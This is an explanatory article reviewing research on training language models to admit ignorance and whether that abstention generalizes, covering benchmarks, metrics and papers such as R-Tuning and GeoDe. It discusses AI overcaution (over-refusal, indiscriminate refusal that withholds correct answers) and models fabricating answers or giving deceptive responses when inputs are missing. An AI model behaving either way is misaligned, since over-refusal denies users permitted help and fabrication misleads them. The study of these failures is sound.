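# Does Training a Model to Admit Ignorance Generalize Beyond the Trained Cases?

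## What it means to train a model to admit ignorance

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. It learns to do this from an enormous body of human writing, very little of which shows the model what it does not know. When it lacks a fact, it will often produce a fluent, specific but false statement instead, which researchers call a hallucination. Developers try to prevent this with further training that teaches the model to abstain, meaning to decline to give a definite answer when it does not know one or when none exists.

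Training a model to admit ignorance can only cover a sample of cases. A developer might collect ten thousand questions where the model should say it doesn't know, but users will still ask about things the collection doesn't cover. Whether the training worked depends largely on how the model responds to those questions.

### Requests that call for abstention

Suppose a user asks for the birthplace of a footballer who played two seasons in a minor league in the 1930s. The model has a knowledge gap if an answer exists but the model does not have it, even if another model does.

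Other requests are unanswerable, meaning that no model could correctly fulfil them as posed. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 datasets that mix such requests with answerable ones, and the causes vary. One user asks when George Orwell wrote *The Adventures of Tom Sawyer*. The premise is false, since Mark Twain wrote it, but OLMo 7B, a small openly released model, replied that Orwell began the book in 1938 and finished it in 1939. Another user asks how much prednisone to give a dog prescribed 5 mg per kilogram, but doesn't mention the dog's weight. A third asks which country will host the 2050 Olympics, which nobody has decided yet. Another request asks a text-only model to translate an audio file from Italian. OLMo, which cannot process audio, made up an Italian speech about national security and translated that.

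Whether a system can fulfil requests of this last kind depends on how it is built. *Recognizing Limits* (Zhang, Xu and Cai, 2025) compiles 1,898 requests that a text-only model cannot fulfil, such as changing a car tyre or finding a nearby shop that sells hammers. The same model could find the shop if it were connected to a search engine.

A good abstention often contains more than the words "I don't know". It might ask the dog's owner what the dog weighs, or name Twain in reply to the question about Orwell. Kirichenko and colleagues count both as abstentions, along with any response that states real uncertainty, which makes scoring harder. They used another language model as the judge, and it matched human labels on 88% of a checked sample. Zhang and his co-authors searched responses for words of apology or denial, a simpler method that can miss a question about the dog's weight.

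Admitting ignorance differs from declining to help someone make a poison. *Know Your Limits*, a survey by Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), covers three grounds for abstaining. The query may be unanswerable, the model may lack the knowledge to answer it reliably, or an answer may conflict with human values such as safety and privacy. Under the survey's scheme, a system should abstain completely if any one of these applies. The first two concern ignorance, broadly understood. The third does not, because a model can know the recipe for the poison, and Kirichenko and colleagues left safety refusals out of their benchmark for that reason. The boundary is not always clear. The survey places questions that ask for a model's personal opinion under human values, whereas the benchmark includes subjective questions as one of its scenarios.

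### Two methods of training

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate written responses. For each of thousands of request-response pairs, the developer adjusts the model's parameters to make the response more probable. To teach abstention, the developer includes admissions of ignorance among the responses. In one form of refusal-aware tuning that Wen and colleagues describe, researchers first ask the model questions, then replace its wrong or uncertain responses with "I don't know" and train on the result. The procedure doesn't give the model the reason a particular question received that response. Many different rules could fit the same examples, and the model may learn any of them.

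In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, usually several for each request, instead of copying supplied ones. A program or a second model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. The developer influences the model through the scoring. In *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025), a correct answer to a maths problem earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses λ points and "I don't know" earns 0, and the prompt states these rules. If the model has a probability p of being right, an attempt earns p − λ(1 − p) on average. That beats abstaining only when p is greater than λ/(1 + λ), so the break-even probability is 50% when λ is 1 and 90% when λ is 9. With no penalty, a guess with any chance of being right scores better on average than abstaining, which is how ordinary scoring rules encourage guessing.

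Developers can also deliberately make tasks impossible and reward the model for admitting that it cannot complete them. OpenAI's August 2025 system card for the GPT-5 models, a safety report, describes training the model this way on coding tasks with an obstacle it could not remove, tasks that relied on web tools OpenAI had disabled, and questions about images OpenAI had removed.

### Labels that fit only one model

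For most unanswerable requests, the right response is the same for every model, so a researcher can publish a thousand questions with false premises and expect them to stay useful for years. But when a question tests for a gap in knowledge, the right label depends on whether the particular model can answer it correctly.

Suppose model A can answer 70 of 100 trivia questions, model B can answer 50, and both can answer 40 of them. A developer then trains B with the labels that suit A, which call for answers to 70 questions and abstention on the other 30. B can answer 10 of those 30, so it learns to claim ignorance of things it knows. It can't answer 30 of the 70, so on those it practises making assertions it has no basis for, which the training was supposed to stop.

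The developer has to find out what the model knows, usually by asking it the same question several times. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) drew four answers to each of 2,000 trivia questions from Qwen3-14B, an open model of moderate size. They marked each answer against a list of accepted answers, which gave them 8,000 labelled examples. They used these to train a separate selector that decides whether to release an answer, but the same kind of sampling can supply labels for training the answering model itself. The labels are rough because automatic marking rejects correct answers whose wording is missing from the list, and the developer has to decide how to treat a question that the model gets right two times out of four.

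It matters which training instructions are paired with refusals. Zhang, Xu and Cai made two versions of an ordinary set of training instructions, replacing some of the responses with refusals, and trained LLaMA-2-7B, a small model, on each. For one version, they had GPT-4 rate each instruction five times for whether a language model could carry it out, and used the ratings to select about 7.5% of the data for refusals. For the other, they replaced the same proportion at random. On an outside collection of infeasible requests, the model with selected refusals declined 73.5% of the time, compared with 14% for the model with random refusals and 13% for a model with no added refusals. On ordinary requests, the random version declined 18.4% of the time and the selected version 8.1%. The gap was much smaller on the researchers' own benchmark (32.1% against 29.1%), so the size of the benefit is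 uncertain. They could use GPT-4's judgement only because all text-only models are unable to do the same things, such as change a tyre. GPT-4 would have been a poor guide to what LLaMA knew, such as which footballers it had heard of.

Labels can also go out of date, since training changes the model that produced them. Reinforcement learning partly avoids this, because each reward is based on an answer the current model has just given. In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train models to abstain on maths problems, without labels marking which problems were too hard.

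### Measuring the result

Researchers describe a trained model's behaviour with several measures. Abstention recall is the share of requests calling for abstention on which the model abstains. The false-abstention rate is the share of requests the model could have answered on which it abstains, and each such abstention is called an over-refusal. Accuracy on answered questions is the share of the model's answers that are correct. Some papers report selective risk, which is the share of answers that are wrong. Coverage is the share of all requests that the model answers.

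An invented example shows why they belong together. Suppose a test contains 100 unanswerable questions and 100 answerable ones, all of which the model answered correctly before the training. Three different training runs then produce three versions of the model, and each version abstains on 95 of the unanswerable questions.

| Version | Unanswerable: abstains / answers | Answerable: right / wrong / abstains | Abstention recall | False-abstention rate | Accuracy on answered | Coverage |
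|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20 / 80 | 100 / 0 / 0 | 20% | 0% | 56% | 90% |
| Selective | 95 / 5 | 92 / 2 / 6 | 95% | 6% | 93% | 49.5% |
| Overcautious | 95 / 5 | 58 / 2 / 40 | 95% | 40% | 89% | 32.5% |
| Indiscriminate | 95 / 5 | 5 / 0 / 95 | 95% | 95% | 50% | 5% |

A developer who reported only the 95% could be describing any of the last three rows. The indiscriminate version reaches that figure by abstaining on 19 of every 20 questions, regardless of their content. The overcautious version is harder to detect because its answers are nearly as accurate as the selective version's. Only the false-abstention rate and the coverage show that it withholds 40 correct answers in every hundred.

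Many papers combine recall and precision into an F1 score, their harmonic mean, where precision is the share of abstentions that were warranted. But F1 can rise even as a model becomes less useful. In the example, the indiscriminate version has an F1 of about 0.66, twice the 0.33 the model had before training, although the training has made it nearly useless.

Papers also define abstention metrics differently, so the same percentage can mean different things in two papers. The recall formula in the survey by Wen and colleagues counts a wrong answer to an answerable question as a missed abstention, while Kirichenko and colleagues use the question's abstention label to decide whether the model should have abstained. The survey's over-abstention measure includes every answerable question, even those the model would have got wrong, so it penalises a model for correctly declining when it lacks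 the knowledge.

Models that know about the same amount can differ widely in how often they decline to answer. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, OpenAI reports that gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, while the older o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly. The newer model left roughly half the questions unanswered and the older one almost none, so 46% of the newer model's answers were right, compared with 24% of the older model's. Greater knowledge also does not guarantee that a model will decline when it should. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI on Anthropic's 2026 models, reports that Claude Fable 5 ranked first on the factual-recall part of the AA-Omniscience test and 15th on the part that measures how often a model declines when it would otherwise be wrong.

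The most convincing result is that coverage and accuracy improved together. On held-out trivia questions, Terven and colleagues' selector reached 30.9% coverage, compared with 20.2% for a simpler confidence filter, and its share of wrong answers was 14.5%, down from 23%. Greater reluctance to answer can't explain both improvements, because it would have lowered coverage.

### Distance from the training cases

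Good figures on familiar material still leave open what the model learned. For that, researchers use held-out tests, on cases or whole kinds of case that they kept out of the training. These vary a great deal in how far they lie from it. In rough order of distance:

1. New questions, with the same subject, phrasing and format as in training. The trivia questions that Terven and colleagues kept aside are a test of this sort.
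2. New wording, either of the question or of the instructions around it. The training prompts in *Honesty over Accuracy* explicitly offer "I don't know" as an option, so a tester could remove the offer and see whether the model still abstains.
3. A new subject, such as medicine or history after training on mathematics, with the cause of the ignorance unchanged.
4. A new format, for instance an open question after training on multiple choice, or a long conversation after training on single questions.
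5. A new reason for not knowing. The model trains on knowledge gaps, say, and then meets false premises or missing details.

The order is a matter of judgement, and a particular model might do poorly on a new format but handle a new reason well enough. Small changes can also hurt performance. When Terven and colleagues moved their selector, unchanged, from one set of factual questions to another, NQ-Open, it scored worse than a system that always abstains.

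Published tests seldom change only one thing from training. Arora and colleagues trained on mathematics and tested on AbstentionBench, which changes the subject, the reason for abstaining, and often the format. Success on such a test would be impressive, but a failure would be hard to diagnose. Other tests may differ too little from training, even when they are described as new. *Abstain-R1* (2026) reports better refusals on two benchmarks that the model never saw in training, but an unseen benchmark can still contain familiar kinds of question, so how much it differs from training depends on what was in the training data.

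OpenAI's figures suggest how much the distance between the training cases and the test cases can matter. In one test, which closely resembles one of the training set-ups, testers removed the images from questions about charts. gpt-5-thinking gave deceptive responses 9% of the time, compared with 87% for the earlier model o3. The gap was smaller on AbstentionBench, where recall was 53% for gpt-5-thinking and 44% for o3. These are two different models, so the abstention training may not account for all of either difference.

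### Three things the model might have learned

If the training produced a general skill of recognising ignorance, abstention recall should stay high and the false-abstention rate should stay low as the tests become less like the training cases. The model should also abstain on the requests it would otherwise have got wrong. Some decline on less similar tests would be only weak evidence against this view, since most skills weaken on unfamiliar tasks.

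A model that had learned only a patchwork of narrow rules would do just as well on new questions of the trained kind. But its recall should drop, perhaps to its level before training, at whichever step removes the feature a rule relied on. Such rules also make the model decline answerable requests that resemble the trained cases. For example, a model that has learned to decline whenever a question mentions a distant year will refuse to name the first leap year after 2050, although the answer is 2052 and requires no knowledge of the future.

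If training makes the model more reluctant to answer in general, recall will rise on every test, including those most distant from the training cases. The general skill would also raise recall, so a test of transfer that contains only unanswerable requests cannot distinguish the two. The test must also include answerable requests at the same distance, where general reluctance would raise the false-abstention rate.

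Even with both halves of the test, the results can mislead in one case. The model may already have had a fair internal estimate of its own uncertainty, and training may only have lowered the threshold at which it abstains. Recall would then rise a good deal and false abstentions only a little, yet the model would be no better at telling hard questions from easy ones. To detect this, a tester has to compare the model before and after training at equal coverage, meaning with the same number of questions answered. The trained model will make fewer mistakes in those answers if it has become better at telling hard questions from easy ones, and the same number if only the threshold has changed.

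A model could also learn different things for different kinds of questions, such as a real skill for knowledge gaps but only a crude rule for false premises. The survey by Wen and colleagues found published support for each view. One group of researchers argues that learning to refuse carries over between tasks, another found that it transfers poorly across domains and models, and two more found that fine-tuning made models wrongly refuse more often.

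## The case that admitting ignorance is a general skill

Researchers who expect abstention training to carry over to new cases hold that, before this training, a large language model already has some information about which questions it can answer. The model seldom uses this information because ordinary fine-tuning shows it an answer to every question, including questions it knows nothing about, and so trains it to guess. On this view, a few thousand examples of "I don't know" only have to teach the model to say this when its existing internal estimate indicates that it can't answer.

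If a model learns to admit ignorance when its internal estimate of its own knowledge is low, that behavior should transfer to new subjects. Suppose a developer trains a model on questions about footballers, and its estimate is low for the obscure ones. If the estimate is also low for obscure medieval bishops, the model should admit ignorance about them too, even though the training examples never mention bishops. This requires that the estimate cover many subjects on roughly the same scale, and that fine-tuning pick up the estimate instead of something easier, such as the topic or phrasing of the question.

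### Early work on self-knowledge

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) trained models to predict, before answering a question, whether they would answer it correctly. The researchers had each model answer every question from TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions, 30 times. If 20 of the 30 answers were right, for example, the question went into the training data 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with the label "I don't know". They gave the model an extra output for a single probability and trained the whole model to make that probability match the labels.

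Kadavath and colleagues then tested the trivia-trained models on unrelated tasks. They measured AUROC, the probability that a model gives a higher confidence score to a question it can answer than to one it can't. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5. The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, reached 0.86 on new trivia questions and 0.93 on arithmetic. Its results were much lower on writing Python functions (0.69), on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems (0.62), and on LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage (0.61). Adding arithmetic, Python and LAMBADA to the training raised the GSM8K result to 0.75, even though the training still included no GSM8K problems. Larger models transferred better than smaller ones. Kadavath and colleagues called the result partial generalization, which seems fair.

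The model's probabilities carried over less well than its ranking of questions. On LAMBADA, the trivia-trained model gave low probabilities to nearly everything. If it had been made to say "I don't know" whenever the probability fell below one half, it would have withheld a great many correct answers. A cutoff can be wrong for a new task even when the model ranks the questions somewhat better than chance.

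Other results suggest that the model's estimate doesn't depend only on remembering which trivia topics are hard. When asked which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, the model put its chance of answering correctly at 18%. The estimate rose to 78% when the question came after a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame, although the training had included no such articles. Useful hints also raised the estimate on maths problems, and hints for a different problem lowered it.

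A model's estimate of whether it can answer a question partly reflects what it knows, but much of it reflects how hard the question is for anyone. Kadavath and colleagues tested this with two models of equal size trained on different text, using only trivia questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. Model A gave an average probability of 46% that it knew the answer to questions only it got right, and 41% for those only model B got right. For B, the figures were 48% and 41%. The distinction may not matter for abstention most of the time, since hard questions are usually the ones a model gets wrong, but it does matter when two models know different things.

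Their models expressed confidence through the added output, not in their answers. In *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) trained GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model, to state its confidence as part of its answer. They fine-tuned it on about 10,000 addition and subtraction questions, each followed by GPT-3's own answer and a confidence, such as "61%", equal to its actual accuracy on that type of question. They then tested it on multiplication and division, and on questions with many right answers, such as naming a prime number below 208.

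On the questions with many right answers, GPT-3's stated confidence had a mean squared error of 22.0 (lower is better), compared with 34.1 for a single fixed confidence chosen from the training data. On multiplication and division, its error was 15.5, no improvement on the fixed confidence (15.3). The first test was harder in an important respect, because GPT-3 was right far more often there than in training and had to state higher confidence to do well, and it remained underconfident.

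Lin and colleagues gave several reasons to think that GPT-3 was drawing on something it already had:

- A simple statistical model that saw only the number of digits, the operation and the number format predicted GPT-3's mistakes less well than GPT-3's stated confidence did. The difference was clear on multiplication and division, but very small on the questions with many right answers.
- Putting 50 examples in the prompt, with no training at all, worked nearly as well as fine-tuning. Fifty sums are too few to teach a new way of judging difficulty across all those tasks, so the examples probably helped GPT-3 to find an ability that was already there.
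- A version of GPT-3 with no training in stating confidence turned each question and answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text. On multiplication and division, a simple classifier that read these embeddings predicted GPT-3's mistakes better than the simple statistical model did, though less well than the stated confidence.

A minor detail in the paper also fits the linking idea. When the researchers used words instead of percentages for the five levels of confidence, arbitrary names such as "john" and "sam" worked slightly better than words like "low" and "high", so the training could apparently attach the estimate to almost any word. But Lin and co-authors acknowledged that the questions' content and format changed little between training and testing. The training labels also described types of sum, so the training encouraged GPT-3 to recognise hard types, whether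 or not it could work out the particular sum.

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, proposed how the transfer might happen. As a question becomes less familiar to a model, its response moves closer to what it learned to say for the unfamiliar examples in its fine-tuning data. A question about an obscure bishop will therefore get a confident answer or "I don't know", depending on which response those examples taught. Any subject can be unfamiliar, so the habit should generalize widely. The account explains knowledge gaps better than false premises, though. A question that wrongly links George Orwell to *Tom Sawyer* may not seem unfamiliar to a language model, because both are familiar to it.

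### R-Tuning and the "meta-skill" claim

The most direct statement of the view comes from Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023), in *R-Tuning*, who describe refusal as a "meta-skill" that doesn't depend on any particular task and that improves with training on several tasks. Their method, a form of refusal-aware tuning, has four steps:

1. Ask the original model every question in the training set once, and compare its answer with the correct one.
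2. Put the questions it got right in a "certain" set and the others in an "uncertain" set.
3. Write out each question with its correct answer, then ask whether the model is sure it answered accurately from its internal knowledge. End the example with "I am sure" for the certain set and "I am unsure" for the uncertain set.
4. Fine-tune the model on these examples.

The uncertain examples still contain the correct answer, so training teaches the model to give the right answer and then express doubt about it. The researchers chose this format to avoid throwing away useful answers. They also tried replacing the answer with a phrase such as "It is impossible to know".

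To test transfer, Zhang and colleagues divided two datasets by subject. ParaRel has short factual questions, such as which country Georgi Parvanov is a citizen of. They trained on questions from 15 of its 31 domains and tested on the other 16. They did the same with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. They measured average precision, which ranks a model's answers by confidence and is higher when right answers rank above wrong ones. It also rises when the model gets more answers right.

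On new questions from the trained subjects, R-Tuning scored higher than ordinary fine-tuning in all six comparisons (three models on two datasets), although most of the margins were under one point. On unseen subjects it scored higher in four of the six. The largest model, LLaMA-13B, did better with R-Tuning by 13 points on ParaRel and 10 on MMLU. But LLaMA-7B scored 74.6 on unseen ParaRel subjects with R-Tuning, against 78.1 with ordinary fine-tuning. If R-Tuning taught a general skill, it should not do worse than a method that doesn't train the model to express doubt, and it is hard to say why it did here. The researchers emphasise the better results at larger sizes. That pattern is only suggestive because they tested just three sizes, but it agrees with the trend in Kadavath and colleagues' work.

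The multi-task claim depends mainly on a second experiment, in which the researchers trained models on five datasets together and tested them on a sixth, HaluEval. R-Tuning beat ordinary fine-tuning at all three model sizes, by 1.7, 1.0 and 4.6 points. But HaluEval was not very different from the training data. One of its questions is about which of two tennis players won more Grand Slam titles, and comes with a passage about one of them. HotpotQA, one of the five training sets, has a question about which of two magazines started first, also with a passage. The benefit was uneven on the five trained datasets too. On two of them, LLaMA-7B did about 10 points worse with R-Tuning than with ordinary fine-tuning, and its average over all six datasets was almost the same with either method (69.1 and 68.9).

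In a third experiment, the researchers gave the models questions that have no answer. FalseQA has questions that contradict common sense, such as why mice can catch cats. NEC asks about invented things, such as the lifespan of the Leogoteo. SelfAware has questions that nobody can settle. After R-Tuning, LLaMA-7B refused 96.6% of the FalseQA questions, 99.2% of the NEC questions and 95.5% of the SelfAware questions. With ordinary fine-tuning it refused 18.4%, 20.6% and 34.8%, even though the prompt told it that it could decline. R-Tuning's labels came from the model's own mistakes on answerable questions, so the training seems to have carried over to a new reason for not knowing.

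None of these tests contained an answerable question, so the refusals could equally reflect a general reluctance to answer. SelfAware includes 2,337 answerable questions, but the researchers left them out.

The ParaRel results for the replacement version provide a partial answer, because ParaRel questions do have answers and the paper reports how many the model attempted. That version refused even more of the unanswerable questions than the main one, between 97.7% and 99.5% for LLaMA-7B, so it is a good version to check for indiscriminate refusal. On unseen ParaRel subjects, it answered only 28% of the questions. It abstained on about 84% of the questions the original model got wrong and about 49% of those the original model got right, as calculated from the original model's accuracy on the whole test and on the questions the trained model answered. If its refusals had been unrelated to whether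 the original model was right, both abstention rates would have been 72%.

So the model could still tell the two kinds of question apart in subjects it had not trained on. But on new questions from the trained subjects, its recall was about 80% and its false-abstention rate about 16%. Changing the subject left recall intact but tripled the false-abstention rate. The transfer was less clean than the refusal rates suggest, which makes those rates hard to interpret. A proper control for the Leogoteo would be questions about the lifespans of real but little-known animals, including some the model can answer.

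R-Tuning also tests a variant that bears on the linking idea. The researchers asked the model each question ten times and labelled the half with the most varied answers "unsure", rather than checking its answers against an answer key. This variant had higher average precision than the main method in all six ParaRel comparisons, including those on unseen subjects, but in only two of the six on MMLU. Labels based on variation in the model's answers can evidently work as well as labels based on its errors, as one would expect if the training attaches words to existing uncertainty.

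The doubt about difficulty applies here too. Zhang and colleagues gave the certain and uncertain questions to a different model, GPT-3.5, and found that its answers varied more on the uncertain ones in most of the datasets. They present this as evidence that the split is sound. It also means a model could meet much of the training objective by learning which questions are hard for language models in general.

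### Testing both kinds of error

Yang, Chern and colleagues (2023), in *Alignment for Honesty*, designed their measures to catch indiscriminate refusal. Their prudence score is how often the trained model abstains on questions that neither it nor the original model answers correctly. Their over-conservativeness score, a false-abstention rate, is how often the trained model abstains on questions that the original model answered correctly. A model that refuses everything scores 100% on both.

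"Alignment for Honesty" trained LLaMA2-Chat-13B on 8,000 TriviaQA questions, after sampling ten answers to each from the model. In the simplest method, Absolute, a question counts as known if at least one of the ten answers is right. The model learns to answer known questions correctly and, for the rest, to apologize and say it can't answer. Confidence-Verb sorts questions the same way but adds a phrase about confidence to the known answers, such as "I'm not completely sure about this, but". Multisample turns all ten answers into separate training examples and replaces each wrong one with the apology, so a question that the model gets right three times in ten appears with three answers and seven apologies.

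Three of the test sets lay outside the training data. Non-AmbigQA has clear factual questions from a different source. PUQA has 1,000 questions about scientific papers published in 2023, which the model could not have read. PKQA has 1,000 questions that the model generated itself and very probably can answer. In the table, P is prudence and O is over-conservativeness, both in percent.

| Method | TriviaQA (trained) | Non-AmbigQA | PUQA | PKQA |
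|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only, no training | P 33.8, O 12.5 | P 19.8, O 5.0 | P 28.9 | O 1.5 |
| Absolute | P 47.7, O 9.9 | P 31.0, O 9.8 | P 34.2 | O 8.0 |
| Confidence-Verb | P 58.9, O 10.7 | P 51.1, O 13.6 | P 79.9 | O 3.6 |
| Multisample | P 67.7, O 15.9 | P 64.7, O 24.4 | P 86.2 | O 9.4 |

Yang and colleagues' results on Non-AmbigQA are better evidence for a general skill than the R-Tuning refusal rates. Confidence-Verb keeps most of its prudence there and withholds only slightly more correct answers than it did on trivia. Multisample keeps nearly all its prudence but withholds more correct answers. Yang and colleagues conclude that the models "genuinely adapt" to known and unknown questions and have not just learned a shortcut in TriviaQA.

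Absolute and Confidence-Verb both taught the model to apologise for exactly the same training questions, but Confidence-Verb also had it grade its confidence in the answers it did give. On PUQA, which asks about papers the model has not read, prudence was 34% with Absolute and 80% with Confidence-Verb. If the model had been learning a list of topics to refuse, the extra confidence phrases should have made little difference. The result makes more sense if the phrases helped the model find an internal scale of confidence, with the apology at its lower end.

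This evidence has limits. The questions in Non-AmbigQA and TriviaQA come from different writers, but both sets have short factual answers, so generalizing from one to the other is a small step. The PUQA questions are all about scientific literature, while PKQA covers whatever topics came up when the model generated its own questions. A model that had learned to admit ignorance on every question about a scientific paper would therefore do well on both. Including questions about famous papers that the model does know would have tested for this.

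The researchers also checked whether the caution spread to unrelated tasks. They had GPT-4 rate the models' responses to requests for summaries, creative writing and general conversation on a scale from 1 to 10. The original model averaged 8.62, Confidence-Verb 8.61 and Multisample 8.56. The training does not seem to have made the model less useful for these tasks.

### Leaving out the borderline cases

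If the training links a model's words to an internal estimate, then mislabelled examples should weaken the link. Automatic marking rejects some correct answers, and methods like R-Tuning label lucky guesses "known". *Purging the Gray Zone* (An, Lou and colleagues, April 2026) presents GeoDe, a method meant to remove such cases.

The GeoDe researchers first asked a model 10,000 TriviaQA questions and recorded which ones it got right. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's activations (the numbers it computes internally while processing text), to predict whether the model would answer correctly. The probe computes *w·x + b*, where *x* is the activations and *w* and *b* are learned from the 10,000 questions. A positive value predicts a right answer and a negative one a wrong answer. Dividing the value by the length of *w* gives the distance from the boundary between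 the two. The probe was little better than chance near the boundary, so when the researchers applied it to the rest of TriviaQA, they kept only the quarter of the questions farthest from the boundary. They then fine-tuned the model to answer those on the positive side and say "I don't know" to those on the negative side. GeoDe only needs the probe to sort trivia questions well enough to clean the labels, so the dispute over whether such probes read a single signal for not knowing doesn't affect it.

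The tests outside the training data were Natural Questions (NQ), a set of questions people had typed into a search engine; SciQ, a set of science exam questions; and SimpleQA. The table gives results for Llama3-8B-Instruct. Each cell shows two F1 scores, the first for answering questions the original model could answer and the second for abstaining on those it couldn't.

| Test set | Prompt only | R-Tuning | GeoDe |
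|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trained) | 78.7 / 35.3 | 77.3 / 71.6 | 80.9 / 73.7 |
| NQ | 61.4 / 56.3 | 47.0 / 78.1 | 54.0 / 78.4 |
| SciQ | 83.3 / 5.6 | 69.9 / 58.2 | 81.9 / 58.5 |
| SimpleQA | 14.6 / 64.0 | 14.6 / 96.1 | 18.4 / 94.8 |

The results on SciQ give the best support for a transferable skill. The untrained model almost never abstained when it should have, even with a prompt that invited it to. GeoDe raised the abstention score from 5.6 to 58.5 and lowered the answering score by less than two points. R-Tuning reached the same abstention score but lost 13 points in answering, so GeoDe's cleaner labels avoided most of that loss.

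The results on NQ are less encouraging. R-Tuning abstained better than the prompt but answered worse, so its combined score, the harmonic mean of the two numbers, was 58.7, the same as the prompt achieved without any training. GeoDe scored 64.0, mostly by answering more of what the model knew. With a second model, Qwen3-8B, GeoDe beat R-Tuning by 2.9 points on NQ and by less than one point on SciQ and SimpleQA.

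An and colleagues also showed that some of the gain came from the choice of examples. Training Qwen3-8B on the quarter of the questions nearest the boundary gave a combined score of 58.0 on NQ, and training on the farthest quarter gave 61.6. A different filter, which kept only questions that the model answered correctly in all ten attempts or in none, gave 60.0.

These tests were fairly close to training. All of them use short factual questions, and the prompt told the model to say "I don't know" when appropriate and showed it three examples. Another test differed much more from training. The researchers gave the model a passage containing the answer to each question, so that mistakes would come from misreading rather than missing knowledge. Without abstention, the model answered 71.2% of the questions correctly and 28.8% incorrectly. The better of the two GeoDe versions answered 55.8% correctly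 and 9.2% incorrectly. It removed about two thirds of the errors and about a fifth of the correct answers. When the researchers added a distracting passage, it removed a similar share of the errors and slightly fewer of the correct answers. Training on forgotten trivia had made the model more likely to abstain when it would have misread the passage than when it would have answered correctly. This is probably the strongest result for the general view, because the test changes both the format and the cause of the errors, and measures lost correct answers as well as wrong ones.

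The researchers repeated the test on unanswerable questions, again with no answerable ones mixed in. After R-Tuning, Llama3-8B refused 91.8% of the FalseQA questions, but Qwen3-8B refused only 67.5%, so the near-perfect figures from 2023 depend partly on the model. GeoDe did no better with Qwen (67.6%). With a prompt alone, Qwen already refused 62.4%, so most of its refusals did not depend on either training method. The researchers add that their method can still make a model refuse questions it could previously answer, and that they have not tried it on models above 8 billion parameters.

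### Partial answers

So far each response has been either an answer or an abstention. A person who knows part of a subject usually says what they know and stops, and a model that can tell in detail what it knows ought to be able to do the same. In *High Accuracy, Less Talk (HALT)*, Franzmeyer, Sravankumar and colleagues (2026) trained models to do this in biography, mathematics, medicine and programming.

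The researchers had the original model write a response to each training prompt, split the response into small statements or steps, and used a larger model with access to the correct answer to find the errors. In biographies, where the facts don't depend on each other, they deleted the false statements. In mathematical solutions, they replaced everything from the first wrong step onwards with "Unsure from here". They then trained the model on the edited responses. To make the model more cautious, they had the original model produce several responses to each prompt and chose a worse one to edit. To make it less cautious, they chose a better one.

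With the most cautious setting, 87% of the statements produced by a single Llama3-70B model trained on all four domains were correct, up from 51% with standard fine-tuning. Its responses were much shorter, containing on average 25% of the material a full answer would need, roughly half as much as with standard fine-tuning.

*High Accuracy, Less Talk (HALT)* includes a control for the possibility that shorter responses are more accurate simply because models tend to make mistakes late in a response. The control's training responses lose a random number of statements from the end, so that their average length matches HALT's. Both methods were scored by an F1 measure that combines correctness with how much the response includes of what the original model could get right. For Llama3-70B, HALT scored higher than the control on biographies (0.68 against 0.26), mathematics (0.87 against 0.75) and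 programming (0.83 against 0.75), and they tied in medicine at 0.88. This suggests that in three of the four domains the model had learned something about the limits of its knowledge, and was not just stopping early.

Franzmeyer and colleagues show that one model can learn to mark the limits of its knowledge in four quite different kinds of task, at the level of single facts and steps. Some of their prompts invite the behaviour directly, by telling the model to write "Unsure from here" if it doesn't know how to continue. They also report no results outside the four training domains, although the existing data would allow a first test, by training on three domains and testing on the fourth.

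## The case that models learn a patchwork of cues

Most of the tests that favour a general skill kept some feature of the training. The questions were still short and factual, or the prompt still invited the model to say that it didn't know. Sceptics suspect that these shared features explain much of the models' success on the tests. They think fine-tuning teaches a model to abstain in response to particular cues, such as a type of question, a turn of phrase or an instruction in the prompt, whether or not it knows the answer.

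### How a cue can stand in for ignorance

During supervised fine-tuning, a model can learn to rely on any feature of a request that predicts the training response, even one unrelated to what the model knows. Researchers call reliance on such a coincidental feature shortcut learning. The model does well on data similar to its training data but fails where the feature no longer predicts the right response.

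Suppose a developer collects 500 trivia questions that a model gets right and 500 that it gets wrong, and labels the wrong ones "I don't know". The model is bad at remembering dates, so 450 of the questions it got wrong begin "In what year", compared with 50 of those it got right. Declining every question with that wording and answering the rest would match 900 of the 1,000 labels. Consulting an internal estimate of its knowledge might match more, but training works by many small adjustments that each strengthen whatever already helps, not by comparing finished strategies and picking the best. Once the model relies on the wording, the 900 examples that fit have little further effect on training, and the model could memorize the other 100.

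Features that never vary in the training data cause a different problem. If every training prompt includes the sentence "Say so if you don't know", the data fit two rules equally well: abstain when ignorant, and abstain only when ignorant and invited to. Adding more examples with the same sentence won't distinguish between these rules, and the model will learn whichever is easier to learn.

People often describe all such failures as overfitting, but that covers three outcomes that look quite different in tests.

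A model may simply memorize its training examples, declining those exact questions and behaving as before on everything else, including new questions of the same kind. Few abstention results fit this pattern. R-Tuning, for instance, also helped on new questions from the trained subjects.

A model may instead learn a narrow rule, such as declining to answer questions about years, that works on new questions of the trained kind but not on other kinds.

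The remaining possibility is that the model learns to abstain only when the prompt contains something like the training instruction. It might then abstain sensibly on subjects as varied as footballers, drugs and medieval bishops, but answer every question when the instruction is missing. A tester who always includes the instruction would mistake this for a general skill, and one who never includes it would conclude that the training had no effect.

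### Strangers' birthplaces and strangers' universities

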